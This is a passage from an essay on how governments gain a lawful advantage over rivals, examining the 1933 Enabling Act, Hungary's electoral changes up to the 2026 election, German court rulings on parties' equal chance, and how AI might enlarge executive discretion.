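The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. It therefore needed the two-thirds attendance and two-thirds vote required under Article 76. Because the Nazis feared that their opponents would stay away, the Reichstag first changed its standing orders to count members absent without excuse as present, and let its president, Hermann Göring, judge the excuses. SA men lined the building. None of the 81 Communists could take part, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing, most of them because they were in prison or had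 fled. The act passed by 444 votes to 94.

It is easy to work out how much the missing 107 deputies mattered.

| Who attends, and how the Centre Party votes | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 444 | 94 | 82.5% |
| The missing 107 attend and vote no | 444 | 201 | 68.8% |
| The missing 107 stay away, and the Centre votes no | 372 | 166 | 69.1% |
| The missing 107 attend, and the Centre votes no | 372 | 273 | 57.7% |

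The act would have passed even with every deputy present, because the Centre Party's 72 deputies voted for it. In a full house, the Centre could have defeated the act by voting no. With 107 opponents missing after the arrests, it could no longer do so alone, although it and its Bavarian sister party together could still have left the act six votes short. The Centre therefore had much less reason to risk its members' safety by resisting.

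The government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June 1933, and under heavy pressure the other parties dissolved themselves by 5 July. On 14 July the cabinet used the Enabling Act to declare the Nazi party the only party in Germany. Anyone who maintained or founded another party could go to prison for up to three years. In the November election adults still had equal votes, but the ballot offered only one list.

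### How much of this was lawful

Lawyers at the time called the change of system a "legal revolution", a phrase that the leading constitutional scholar Heinrich Triepel brought into use in an April 1933 newspaper article. Mehring writes that everybody knew its legality was doubtful in many respects. He cites the historian Karl Dietrich Bracher, who judged that the decrees after the fire bore the clear mark of a breach of the constitution and that the passage of the Enabling Act was formally unlawful.

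Hindenburg had the power to appoint Hitler and dissolve the Reichstag, and the fire decree at least rested on an article of the constitution. Excluding the Communists had no such basis, because voters had elected them and no law had yet cancelled their seats. The Reichsrat, which represented the states, also had to consider the Enabling Act and approved it unanimously. By then, however, the national government had put its own commissioners in charge of states it did not control. It had also taken the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat from Braun's ministers, although the Leipzig court had left them that right in October.

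The regime also broke the act, which protected the existence of the Reichsrat and the powers of the president. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 and merged the presidency with Hitler's office that August.

In a note he later added to his Nuremberg statement, quoted by Günther, Schmitt claimed that Hitler had used legality as his "strongest weapon". As evidence, he cited the fact that the regime twice took the trouble to extend the Enabling Act. The extensions show that the regime cared about having a legal basis, but they don't show that this basis was valid.

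The events of 1933 are therefore poor evidence that an incumbent can shut rivals out lawfully, because at each important step the government either broke a rule or relied on an earlier breach. They are much better evidence for the presumption of legality. The printed decrees had the right signatures, officials carried them out, and by the time anyone could have tested them, no independent body was left to do so. But people also faced beatings and prison camps, so it is hard to say how many obeyed because an order looked valid and how many because they were afraid.

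### Hungary's election laws after 2010

Unlike the Nazis, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a large enough majority to change the constitution in an election that nobody seriously disputes, and then changed the rules by the prescribed procedure. The figures below for 2010 and 2022 come from Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), the vote shares for 2014 and 2018 from the political science site Good Authority, and the final result for 2026 from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

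| Election | Winner | Share of the party-list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 48% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

Orbán did not write the rules behind the first row. Hungary's election law of 1989 favoured whoever came first, and in 1994 it gave the Socialists 54 percent of the seats for 33 percent of the vote. Together with their coalition partner, they had enough seats to amend the constitution. To reassure people, the coalition added a clause requiring four fifths of parliament to replace the whole constitution. But two thirds were enough to repeal the clause, so it gave no protection against the next party to win that large a majority. Fidesz repealed it soon after taking office.

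Fidesz amended the constitution twelve times in its first year and then passed a new one on a party-line vote, after nine days of debate. It also redrew every electoral district. The smallest had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the larger districts were in areas where the left was strong. Scheppele cites a study which found that if Fidesz and the left won equal votes, Fidesz would get ten more seats, and that on the new map it would have won the election it lost in 2006. Only a two-thirds majority could change the boundaries again.

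Nederland Rechtsstaat's account describes two other changes. Fidesz abolished the second round of voting in the districts, in which opposition voters could have united behind the strongest challenger. It also introduced "winner compensation". Hungarians vote once for a district candidate and once for a party list. The lists had long received the votes cast for losing candidates, and now they also received the votes a winner did not need. A candidate who won by 20,000 to 12,000 added 7,999 votes to the party's list.

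These were express powers, used openly. Orbán's government benefited from the political premium in other ways. A government may choose where it advertises, and his withdrew its advertising from critical newspapers and stations until many failed and his friends could buy them cheaply. In 2022 the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television. By 2016 about 223,000 people depended on a public work scheme in which local mayors, mostly from Fidesz, handed out the jobs. Researchers found that some of these workers had been threatened with dismissal if they voted the wrong way, which goes beyond the premium and is abuse.

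In 2022 Fidesz led the united opposition by 20 points, and almost any electoral system would have given it a majority. The electoral rules mattered more in 2014 and 2018, when Fidesz won less than half the vote but kept the power to rewrite the constitution. If seats had been proportional to votes, it would have had to look for a partner.

### The election of April 2026

Scheppele concluded in 2022 that Orbán could remain in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. He still controlled them when he lost the election of 12 April 2026. Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz won 52. Turnout reached a record 79.6 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

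The electoral system is part of the explanation. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that small rural districts gave a bonus to whoever won the countryside. Fidesz had always won it. Magyar had spent twenty years in Fidesz and knew how the system worked, so he campaigned in villages for two years, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022 with the party names exchanged.

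The comparison with 2022 separates a bonus for whichever party comes first from a bias that helps one particular party even when the votes are equal, as the district map did. People often call both rigging. In 2026 the bonus went to Tisza, which got six more seats than Fidesz had won in 2022, although its lead was smaller, at about 15 points. A bias worth ten seats might have decided a close election, but it wasn't enough to overcome Tisza's lead.

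Orbán's government had also used its other advantages against Magyar. A prosecutor pursued him over a phone thrown into the Danube, and the security services infiltrated his campaign. The Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up to look into possible foreign influence, investigated him. Its mandate was extremely open-ended, and Hungarian courts could not review what it did. But Magyar had a seat in the European Parliament, which a domestic majority could not replace. The Parliament refused to lift his immunity, so the prosecutor could not proceed.

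Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, takes the outcome as evidence that such regimes are more vulnerable than they look. That seems right for governments that still hold real elections, though Fidesz's rivals had to wait a long time, sixteen years, to win. Fidesz had made it harder for them to win but never illegal, and Orbán conceded quickly when they did. The premium protected him from a divided opposition and would probably have protected him from a narrow defeat, but it could not make up for an opposition lead of 15 points. A government willing to ban Tisza in 2025 would not have had to run against it, so we can learn little from Hungary about how the premium works for a ruler who will do anything to keep power.

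### What a new government may do with inherited rules

Magyar took over a constitution written to let a government with two thirds of parliament do almost anything, as well as the officials serving under it. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) identifies these officials as the main obstacle, because Orbán had appointed loyal people for six, nine or twelve years, longer than a parliamentary term. Only five of the fifteen constitutional judges were due to leave within four years.

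She also describes how Orbán's allies could use the budget rules against a later government. Parliament must adopt a budget by 31 March each year, a council of three Orbán appointees must consent to it, and the president can dissolve parliament if the deadline passes. Two council members and a friendly president could therefore force an election every spring. Schmitt thought the winner takes over the premium from the loser, and he did not consider that the loser's allies might keep part of it after the loser leaves office.

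Tisza answered with constitutional amendments. One, in June 2026, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past years, so in practice it bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. It will also apply to Magyar (Bayer 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). On 13 July parliament passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6. Its aim was to remove President Tamás Sulyok, according to Spike's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

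Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that the amendment allows the removal of a president who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment, limits members of parliament to twelve years in office, and requires constitutional judges to retire at 70. Fidesz boycotted the vote. Its own amendment of 2013 had barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments, and that restriction now helped its opponents.

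Parliament then elected András Baka president by 140 votes to 6, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Hungary’s Next Steps*. Baka had headed the Supreme Court until Fidesz ended his term early, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that Hungary had violated his rights. He is a reassuring choice, but a majority had ended his predecessor's term in much the same way as Fidesz ended his, by changing the constitution.

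Paul McCarthy of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, takes Fidesz's side. His *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (2026) argues that voters did not authorise Magyar to weaken barriers that had defended Hungary's sovereignty against Brussels. The word "barriers" is too generous, since the same officials raised few objections while Fidesz governed. But one need not sympathise with Orbán to share the worry. Sadurski, who describes Orbán's rule as a destruction of checks and balances, also writes that Magyar is fighting fire with fire and that nobody yet knows whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy.

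The equal chance helps distinguish these measures. It protects parties, so Fidesz keeps its legal way back to power even if Orbán cannot lead the next government. The term limit also binds the people who wrote it, but counting past years removed their main rival at once, whereas counting only future years would have bound both men equally. The twelve-year limit on members of parliament raises a similar doubt, because if earlier terms count, it hurts a party whose leading members have sat for decades much more than one that entered parliament in April.

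The replacement of judges and the president is harder to assess. If they had stayed, the defeated party could have gone on blocking the winners, and the 53 percent who voted for Tisza could reasonably have asked what their victory had achieved. But removing them leaves the winners with fewer checks than any democrat should want. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) describes a government with both a constitutional majority and high public trust, so restraint depends largely on the government itself.

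The best evidence of Tisza's intentions would be a rule that limits its own power. Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, reports that after adopting a new constitution, Tisza intends to pass a more proportional election law within a year and a half to two years. The law would make two-thirds majorities harder to win. With strictly proportional seats, Tisza's own 53 percent would have given it about 106 seats, or perhaps 109 after leaving out parties below the threshold. Either is enough to govern, but far short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. The plan would take effect only after the current majority had finished using its power, so Hungarians will have to judge it when the law exists.

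### How often governments lose elections

Adam Przeworski counted national elections around the world over more than two centuries and reports in *Why Bother with Elections?* (2018) that governments lost only about one in five. In an earlier article, he found that power changed hands through 544 elections and 577 coups between 1788 and 2008. He also found that 68 countries, including China and Russia, had by then never changed their governing party through an election.

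The low rate of defeat reflects popularity and fraud as well as the premium, and Przeworski's totals alone cannot separate these effects. Many of the elections he counts were not open. In some countries the opposition could not run, and in others officials made up the results. Governments also sometimes win because people like them.

His more useful finding is that a country's first handover of power after an election defeat is rare and difficult, but later ones tend to follow more quickly. This fits the idea that parties give up office more readily when they have seen losers return to power. The countries that manage a first peaceful change may also have already been the ones likely to manage a second.

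In Hungary, governments lost four of the five elections held between 1994 and 2010, winning only in 2006. Under the rules Fidesz then wrote, the government won three elections and lost one. Four elections are too few to prove much, and the opposition was weak in most of them, but the change is in the direction Schmitt would have predicted.

In established democracies, holding office has lately been more of a burden than an advantage. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country in 2024 lost vote share, the first time this had happened in nearly 120 years of records. Some of those parties still stayed in office.

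Scheppele reports two studies from 2025 on what happens after a country starts to recover from authoritarian rule. Marina Nord and colleagues looked at 102 such turnarounds since 1900 and found that nearly 70 percent ended in democracy. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr examined democracies that had recovered in the last thirty years and found that 90 percent suffered another authoritarian episode within five years.

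The two results are compatible, because a country can regain democracy and then begin to lose it again, and an episode of decline does not always end in dictatorship. They suggest that winning one election against an entrenched government is easier than keeping the next few open. Five years from Hungary's change of government is 2031, a year after the next parliamentary election is due.

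## Equal chance as a rule that courts enforce against governments

The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, does not mention an equal chance. Article 21 lets people found parties freely and gives parties a role in forming the people's political will, and Article 38 requires equal elections. In 1950 two law professors argued that parties must also have equal chances in the competition for votes. They were Ernst Forsthoff, a former student of Schmitt's, and Gerhard Leibholz, who had fled to England in 1938. Lipphardt points out that neither named a source, and that an article on parties Leibholz published that April did not yet contain the idea.

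The Federal Constitutional Court opened in 1951 with Leibholz among its judges. It first set out the principle of equal chance on 5 April 1952, citing Forsthoff. The parliament of Schleswig-Holstein had raised the threshold for winning seats from 5 to 7.5 percent of the vote. The state's Danish minority party had won 5.5 percent at the previous election. The court struck down the higher threshold. According to Lipphardt, the court first used the short word *Chancengleichheit* that October, in the judgment that banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party.

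Lipphardt holds that the principle's theoretical basis comes from the Weimar debate, and he found the same short word in Kirchheimer and Leites's review of 1933. Those who wrote in 1950 cited nobody, so the evidence that the principle came from Schmitt is the similar wording and Forsthoff's training. That origin is likely but not certain, because Leibholz had been writing about equality before the law since the 1920s. In any case, Schmitt had concluded that a judge who stands above parliament ends the parliamentary legislative state. West Germany had just appointed such a judge, and the court adopted Schmitt's requirement without that conclusion.

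### When a majority writes the rules of its own election

German law usually lets a statute treat people differently if there is a sensible reason, but the standard for parties is stricter. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that equality between parties is formal, like equal suffrage, and that any interference with it needs a constitutional justification. The court normally demands a compelling reason for electoral laws because, as it has explained, a parliamentary majority has its own interests at stake when it writes them and may be thinking mainly of staying in power.

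A law can violate formal equality without naming a party. Until 1958 donors could deduct gifts to parties from their taxable income. A gift of 1,000 marks cost 500 for someone who paid tax at 50 percent, but 800 for someone who paid 20 percent. The state was in effect adding more to the gifts of the rich, and so to the parties they preferred. The court struck the deduction down. It required the state to stop increasing differences in wealth between the parties' supporters, but not to even them out. Kirchheimer and Leites had drawn a similar line between a chance that the law can guarantee and odds that it cannot.

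Most of the disputes have been about thresholds.

| Ruling | Election | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Parliament of Schleswig-Holstein | 7.5% | Unconstitutional |
| 1979 | European Parliament | 5% | Upheld |
| 1990 | First Bundestag of reunited Germany | 5% of the whole country's vote | Unconstitutional |
| 2008 | Local councils in Schleswig-Holstein | 5% | Unconstitutional |
| 2011 | European Parliament | 5% | Unconstitutional |
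| 2014 | European Parliament | 3% | Unconstitutional |
| 2024 | Bundestag | 5%, with no exception for local strongholds | Unconstitutional without an exception |

The usual argument for a threshold is that a parliament split into many small groups cannot form a government. The court accepts this argument for the Bundestag but has become much less willing to accept it for other bodies. Its *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 13. Februar 2008* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2008) allows a 5 percent threshold for local councils only if their work would probably suffer without one, so a general worry about splinter parties is not enough.

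The rulings on European elections show how far courts can take this rule. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 9. November 2011* (2011) struck down a threshold of the kind the court had upheld in 1979, because the judges no longer saw a need that could justify it. Parliament then tried a 3 percent threshold, which the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 26. Februar 2014* (2014) also rejected, though it left room for a different answer if conditions change considerably. Three months later the far-right NPD won a seat in the European Parliament with 1 percent of the German vote. But the parties in government could still seek a threshold through the European Union, whose governments agreed in 2018 to require thresholds of between 2 and 5 percent in the largest countries. In 2024 the court dismissed complaints against Germany's approval of that agreement.

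The 1990 ruling is the best example of a court acting in time. East German parties had only had months to organise, and a nationwide threshold of 5 percent would have shut most of them out. On 29 September, nine weeks before the election, the court required special rules. Parliament then applied the threshold separately in the east and the west. The successor to East Germany's ruling communist party won 17 seats because it got 11 percent in the east, despite getting only 2.4 percent nationally. An alliance that included civil rights activists who had opposed the communist party won eight seats.

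The electoral law of 2023 is a harder case because it had a respectable purpose. The Bundestag had grown to 736 members, and the governing Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats reduced it to 630. Under their law, a candidate who wins a constituency gets a seat only if the party's share of the list vote covers it. They also abolished the rule that let a party with three constituency wins keep its proportional share of the seats even if it fell below 5 percent. The Left, then in opposition, had entered the Bundestag through that rule in 2021. The Christian Social Union, also in opposition, stands only in Bavaria and had won 45 constituencies but just 5.2 percent of the national vote.

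The Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024) reports that the court upheld the new way of allotting seats and found only the threshold unconstitutional. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court approves downsizing parliament* (2024) explains that parties below the threshold therefore keep their proportional seats if they win at least three constituencies. A note to the *Federal Elections Act* keeps this condition in force until parliament amends the provision. In the February 2025 election, neither opposition party needed this exception. The Free Democrats, who had helped to write the law, fell to 4.3 percent and lost all their seats.

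Power over electoral law is expressly granted, so these rulings mostly limit an advantage that lies outside the political premium. But they also weaken the presumption of legality, because a majority that treats parties unequally has to show a good reason for it. They leave immediate enforceability in place. For example, the 2011 ruling found the threshold used in the 2009 European election invalid, but the members who had won seats under it kept them until 2014.

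The same weakness came up in 2025, when the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance won 4.98 percent of the vote, about 9,500 votes short of entering the Bundestag. If it had entered, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were about to form a government with 328 of the 630 seats, would have had no majority. The party wanted a recount, but in March the court dismissed its urgent applications as inadmissible, because complaints about an election go first to the newly elected Bundestag. The complaint was therefore first decided by a parliament whose governing majority depended on the outcome. The Bundestag rejected it in December, and only then could the party challenge the result itself before the court.

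### Graded equality

Equal treatment is harder to define when the state hands something out. A public broadcaster that gives parties free airtime before an election could give each of them the same number of minutes, or give more to parties with more support. Germany's Parties Act of 1967 lets authorities grade such benefits by a party's importance, which they measure mainly by past election results. But if the largest party gets 60 minutes, any party with a full parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least 30.

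Lipphardt traced how the court came to accept graded treatment of parties. It began with a ban on treating parties differently, then allowed exceptions, then treated equality and grading as two permissible options, and finally made grading the rule and equality the exception. He objected that this made a special principle of party equality redundant, since the general principle that like cases be treated alike would give the same result. He wanted authorities to treat parties alike without weighing their importance. His book opens with Rosa Luxemburg's remark that freedom is always the freedom of those who think differently, and he based equal treatment on the freedom to found and run a party.

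Under grading, a party that did well in the last election gets more airtime, which helps it do well in the next one. A new party gets the least airtime, although it has more to explain than the others. If holding office helped the established party win its votes, grading carries part of that advantage into the next campaign.

Strict equality also has drawbacks. In 2025, 29 parties stood for the Bundestag. If they had shared 100 minutes of airtime equally, each would have got less than three and a half, and voters would have spent most of the time listening to parties that hardly anyone supported. A large party could also have split into five and collected five shares. Lipphardt was right that grading favours the parties that are already strong, but some grading seems hard to avoid, and a generous minimum share is probably a better remedy than identical shares.

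State funding works in a similar way, but the Parties Act partly corrects for size by paying a higher rate for a party's first four million votes than for the rest. Small parties therefore get more per vote, though far less in total. In 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took about two weeks to raise the annual limit on this funding from 165 to 190 million euros. The court annulled the increase in January 2023 because parliament had not shown that the parties needed it. Strict review can therefore apply to party funding as well as votes, although in this case it took more than four years.

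Parties outside parliament also have to collect signatures before they can stand, up to 2,000 for a list in one state and 200 for a constituency candidate. Parties already established in the Bundestag or a state parliament are exempt. The Ecological Democratic Party, a small party without such seats, argued that parliament should have dropped or eased this duty when it revised the electoral law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful Organstreit application against signature quorums required in order to nominate candidates* (2024) reports that it lost. On the same day, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful application for a preliminary injunction* (2024), the court dismissed a request to waive the signatures for the early election of February 2025. The requirement does not shut small parties out, but the early election left them much less time to meet it.

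### Brochures, press releases and press conferences

Before the election of October 1976, the federal press office and several ministries distributed millions of leaflets and bought advertisements that listed the achievements of the government, a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats. The Christian Democrats challenged this in court and won, as Kliegel recounts in *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials vs. the Political Parties’ Right*. The judges started from the idea, in a 1966 ruling on party funding, that political opinion has to form among the people and move up to the state, and that the state should not produce it from above (headnotes in APuZ's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung*, 1966). They ruled that a government may explain its policies but may not use public money to campaign for re-election.

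One passage of the 1977 judgment comes very close to Schmitt. According to Kliegel, the court held that a majority must consider the minority's interests and neither remove nor reduce its chance of becoming the majority. The ban on reducing that chance goes further than Schmitt, who required only that the way to power stay legally open. Schürmann's study of government publicity, finished in 1991, uses Schmitt's phrase about the premium on lawful possession of power to describe the advantage a government has.

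The court ruled five months after the election. The coalition had won 253 seats to 243 and stayed in office. As with the banned rally, the judgment could help only in later campaigns.

The rules of 1977 were hard to use even in later campaigns. In January 1980, three months before a state election, the government of the Saarland distributed at least 300,000 copies of an eight-page brochure laid out like a newspaper. It carried 22 photographs, several of them of the state's leader, and cost about 85,000 marks of public money. The opposition calculated that this was equivalent, in proportion to population, to more than 16 million copies nationwide. The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (1980), adopted the 1977 rules but dismissed the complaint. Because it is often hard to tell information from advertising, the judges required a serious accumulation of massive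 and obvious transgressions, and they held that a single brochure did not meet that standard. The opposition also challenged the whole series of brochures, which had begun in 1974, but that challenge came years too late.

This standard gives the government the benefit of the doubt, so a rule meant to limit the premium reintroduces the presumption of legality. The courts' reason was that voters cannot judge a government that never explains itself. The German Federal Government's *Right to information* cites the 1977 judgment as the basis for a duty to inform the public but does not mention that the government lost the case.

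Statements by ministers reached the court much later. In November 2015 the AfD planned a rally in Berlin under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". Three days before it, Johanna Wanka, the education minister, wrote on her ministry's website that people should show the red card to the AfD instead. On the day of the rally, the court ordered her to take the statement down. Its full judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), holds that official criticism interferes with a party's equal chance if it may keep people away from the party's event. Ministers may answer objections to their policies factually, but they have no right to respond to attacks with similar attacks. Because the injunction took effect within days, it reduced the advantage that a government gets from immediate enforceability, which the 1977 judgment had not done.

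The most disputed ruling concerns Angela Merkel. In February 2020 the parliament of Thuringia elected a Free Democrat as minister-president by 45 votes to 44, apparently with the help of the AfD. At a press conference in South Africa with the country's president, Merkel, then chancellor, called the election "unforgivable", said its result had to be undone, and spoke of a bad day for democracy. Her government's websites published the transcript.

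In June 2022 the court ruled by five votes to three that both the remarks and their publication had violated the AfD's right to equal opportunities. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022), Merkel spoke as chancellor, since she was at a government press conference and did not say otherwise, and she took sides against a competing party. A good enough reason, such as keeping her coalition together or protecting Germany's reputation abroad, could have justified this. A chancellor has wide latitude in judging such needs, but Merkel had to show plausibly that the need existed. The court was not persuaded that the coalition needed her remarks, because her party's leader had already condemned the election and the coalition had already arranged to meet about it.

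Here the court limited one part of the premium, the power to apply open-ended terms. "Stability" and "standing in the international community" are as open-ended as "public order", and the judges did not accept the chancellor's own assessment of them as sufficient. They reasoned that if it were, she could intervene against rival parties almost without limit.

Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented, arguing that governing is party politics because ministers choose whom to listen to and which interests to favour, and that voters know this. She thought a government that appears neutral is more likely to mislead voters than one that openly takes sides. She would have forbidden ministers to spend public money on their parties but would not have restricted what they said. The Verfassungsblog article *Das Merkel-Urteil verpasst die Chance, den Willen zur Verfassung zu stärken* (2022) likewise argues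 that the majority stretched the duty of neutrality too far.

Wallrabenstein's argument about speech is more convincing than the majority's. Under the majority's rule, Merkel could have lawfully used the same words if she had first made clear that she was speaking as a party politician, and newspapers would have printed much the same headline, so the rule barely restricts a well-advised government. It works better for money and official websites, where both sides largely agree that a party in office should not use resources its rivals lack, though Wallrabenstein would not have applied it to this transcript. By the time of the judgment, Merkel had retired, and the man elected in Thuringia had resigned within days of taking office.

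None of these cases limits the ordinary power of officials to decide who is dangerous. On 2 May 2025, four days before a new government took office, Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the whole AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist. The agency answers to the interior minister, who belonged to a rival party. The AfD sued, and within a week the agency agreed not to use the label until a court had ruled on the party's urgent request. That suspended the classification's legal effect, but newspapers had already reported it. The agency may well have been right about the AfD, but a party loyal to the constitution would have suffered the same publicity while it waited for a court.

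### The American versions

American lawyers reached a similar principle without Schmitt. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that unelected judges should overrule an elected legislature when the political process has broken down, not when they disagree with its policies. The process breaks down, for example, when people in office block the channels of political change to keep themselves in and their rivals out. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team has an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team has scored.

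Ely would therefore have judges leave taxes, schools and industry to the majority. But he also wanted courts to protect minorities whom the majority shuts out through prejudice, even if everyone can vote, which the equal chance does not do. Ely's rule would protect the 49 citizens who speak the smaller language from laws that treat them worse than other citizens, but it would not stop them from losing every election.

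Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes thought that courts should look for harm to competition between parties rather than harm to individual voters. *Politics as Markets* (1998) compares parties to firms that collude or use their position to keep competitors out, and calls the result a partisan lockup. In one example, a Hawaii voter named Alan Burdick found in 1986 that the only candidate on the ballot for his district's seat in the state legislature was a Democrat, and the state did not let him write in another name. The Supreme Court upheld the write-in ban in 1992 because it considered the burden on the individual voter slight. Issacharoff and Pildes objected that the Court should have asked how the ban helped a party that had dominated Hawaii for decades.

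Their approach also covers agreements between the two largest parties to keep a third one out, a case that is easy to miss in Schmitt's talk of 51 against 49. They criticised a 1997 ruling that let Minnesota forbid candidates to stand for two parties at once. Such joint candidacies are one of the few ways a small American party can gain influence. Germany's 2018 increase in party funding was a milder case. Two large parties voted for it together, and smaller parties challenged it in court.

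The comparison to markets runs into trouble because nobody knows how much competition is enough. Nathaniel Persily, another election lawyer, objected that judges would have to choose a standard for themselves, and that voters can still throw out politicians who draw safe districts. The Supreme Court went further in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), holding by five votes to four that federal courts cannot decide whether district boundaries favour one party too much. One of the maps in that case came from North Carolina, where a Republican leader had said he wanted ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones only because he did not think eleven and two was possible.

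Under proportional representation, a party's share of the vote shows roughly how many seats it should have, so the German court has an easier task than American judges, who lack that baseline. If no court intervenes, parties can end up in the race that Schmitt described, even if neither side bans anybody. In 2025 Republicans in Texas redrew the state's districts to gain about five seats in Congress, and California voters responded by approving a map meant to give the Democrats about five.

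### Who chooses the judges

A court that supervises the majority is of little use if the majority can choose its members. The Federal Constitutional Court has two panels of eight judges. The Bundestag elects half of each panel, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, elects the other half, each by a two-thirds majority. In practice the established parties have divided the nominations among themselves, so a party like the AfD has had no say in them.

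These judges have ruled against the interests of the parties that chose them. The AfD won against Wanka and against Merkel, and the court has repeatedly ruled for tiny parties on electoral thresholds. These rulings do not show that the judges have no politics. Andreas Voßkuhle, a former president of the court, argues in a chapter of Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?*, that nobody can cleanly separate law from politics and that constitutional courts are political institutions. If he is right, how a country selects its judges matters even more.

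Until the end of 2024, much of the court's structure was set by ordinary statute. A simple majority in the Bundestag could have added a third panel and filled its share of the seats, or abolished the two-thirds rule. With Hungary and Poland in mind, the Bundestag amended the Basic Law on 19 December 2024 by 600 votes to 69. The Basic Law now fixes the number of panels and judges, their single twelve-year term, the retirement age of 68 and the binding force of the court's decisions. The Christian Democrats, who were in opposition but led the polls, voted for the amendment even though they expected to govern soon and would be bound by it.

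The two-thirds rule for electing judges is still only in the statute. Putting it in the constitution would have given any group with a third of the seats a permanent veto. The amendment addresses such vetoes by allowing a statute to let the Bundesrat elect a judge if the Bundestag fails to agree on one in time, and vice versa.

Both parts of this problem soon appeared. Two thirds of the members of the Bundestag elected in 2025 is 420. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together have 413, so they need votes from the Left or the AfD to reach that number. In July 2025 the governing parties called off the election of three judges because many Christian Democrats would not support one of the Social Democrats' candidates, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. She withdrew in August, and the Bundestag filled all three posts in September.

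The Bundestag elects eight of the sixteen judges, each for twelve years, so about two or three of its seats fall vacant during a four-year term. If a future government with a simple majority repealed the two-thirds rule and appointed only loyal judges, it would need roughly three terms to fill all eight seats. It would then have four of the eight judges in each panel, and could not add more judges without amending the constitution.

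But a majority that captured only the four judges whom the Bundestag elects to a panel could still block most rulings against itself, because the court cannot find that the government has violated the constitution when a panel splits evenly. It could not use those four judges to ban a rival party, because that takes six votes.

The amendment thus slows capture, giving voters two or three elections in which to stop it. It does much less against a party with two thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, because that party could amend the constitution again. In Hungary, 53 percent of the vote produced a two-thirds majority in a single-chamber parliament. In Germany's proportional system, a party would need almost two thirds of the votes that count towards seats and would also have to govern in most of the states.

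## Whether control of advanced AI would enlarge the premium

The German courts that restrained ministers had only a few acts to review at a time. When opponents complained about a ministry's brochure or a statement a minister had posted, judges could spend months on the case. A government that uses AI to make and carry out decisions could act thousands of times in those months, with far fewer officials, and all three parts of the political premium might grow.

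The lawyers and researchers who worry most about AI and executive power do not discuss Schmitt's premium, so applying it to AI is an inference from his argument and theirs.

### Open-ended terms at scale

Vague statutes used to affect few people at once, because an official had to study each case. The police chief in the example of the banned rally judged one march. A police force with a good language model could have it read every event notice and public post in the country and mark the ones that seem to endanger public order.

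In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues that AI could remove this limit. American prosecutors have always had to choose which violations to pursue, and legislators set harsh penalties knowing that most minor offences would go unpunished. Rozenshtein imagines a president using a single AI system to find every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and issue orders against all of them. Without any change to its text, the law would then be much harsher than legislators intended.

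Rozenshtein values discretion in enforcement because it leaves room for mercy, but it also threatens rival parties. Enforcing every rule against everyone would hurt the government's supporters as much as its opponents. A government gains a bigger advantage if it can detect every violation and still choose which ones to pursue. Suppose the parties' local branches commit 2,000 small offences during a campaign, such as filing accounts late or using loudspeakers without a permit, and half of the offending branches belong to the opposition. If officials can find only 40 offences, they have little to choose from. If AI finds all 2,000, the government can prosecute 300 opposition branches and ignore its own, and each prosecution will be legally sound.

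AI would also make judgements more uniform. If 500 police chiefs each decide what counts as a danger, some will allow the opposition's rallies. A single system would apply one standard everywhere, and a minister could change that standard with one instruction. This uniformity could help the opposition too. A court with access to the system could submit the same rally request under different party names and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a police chief.

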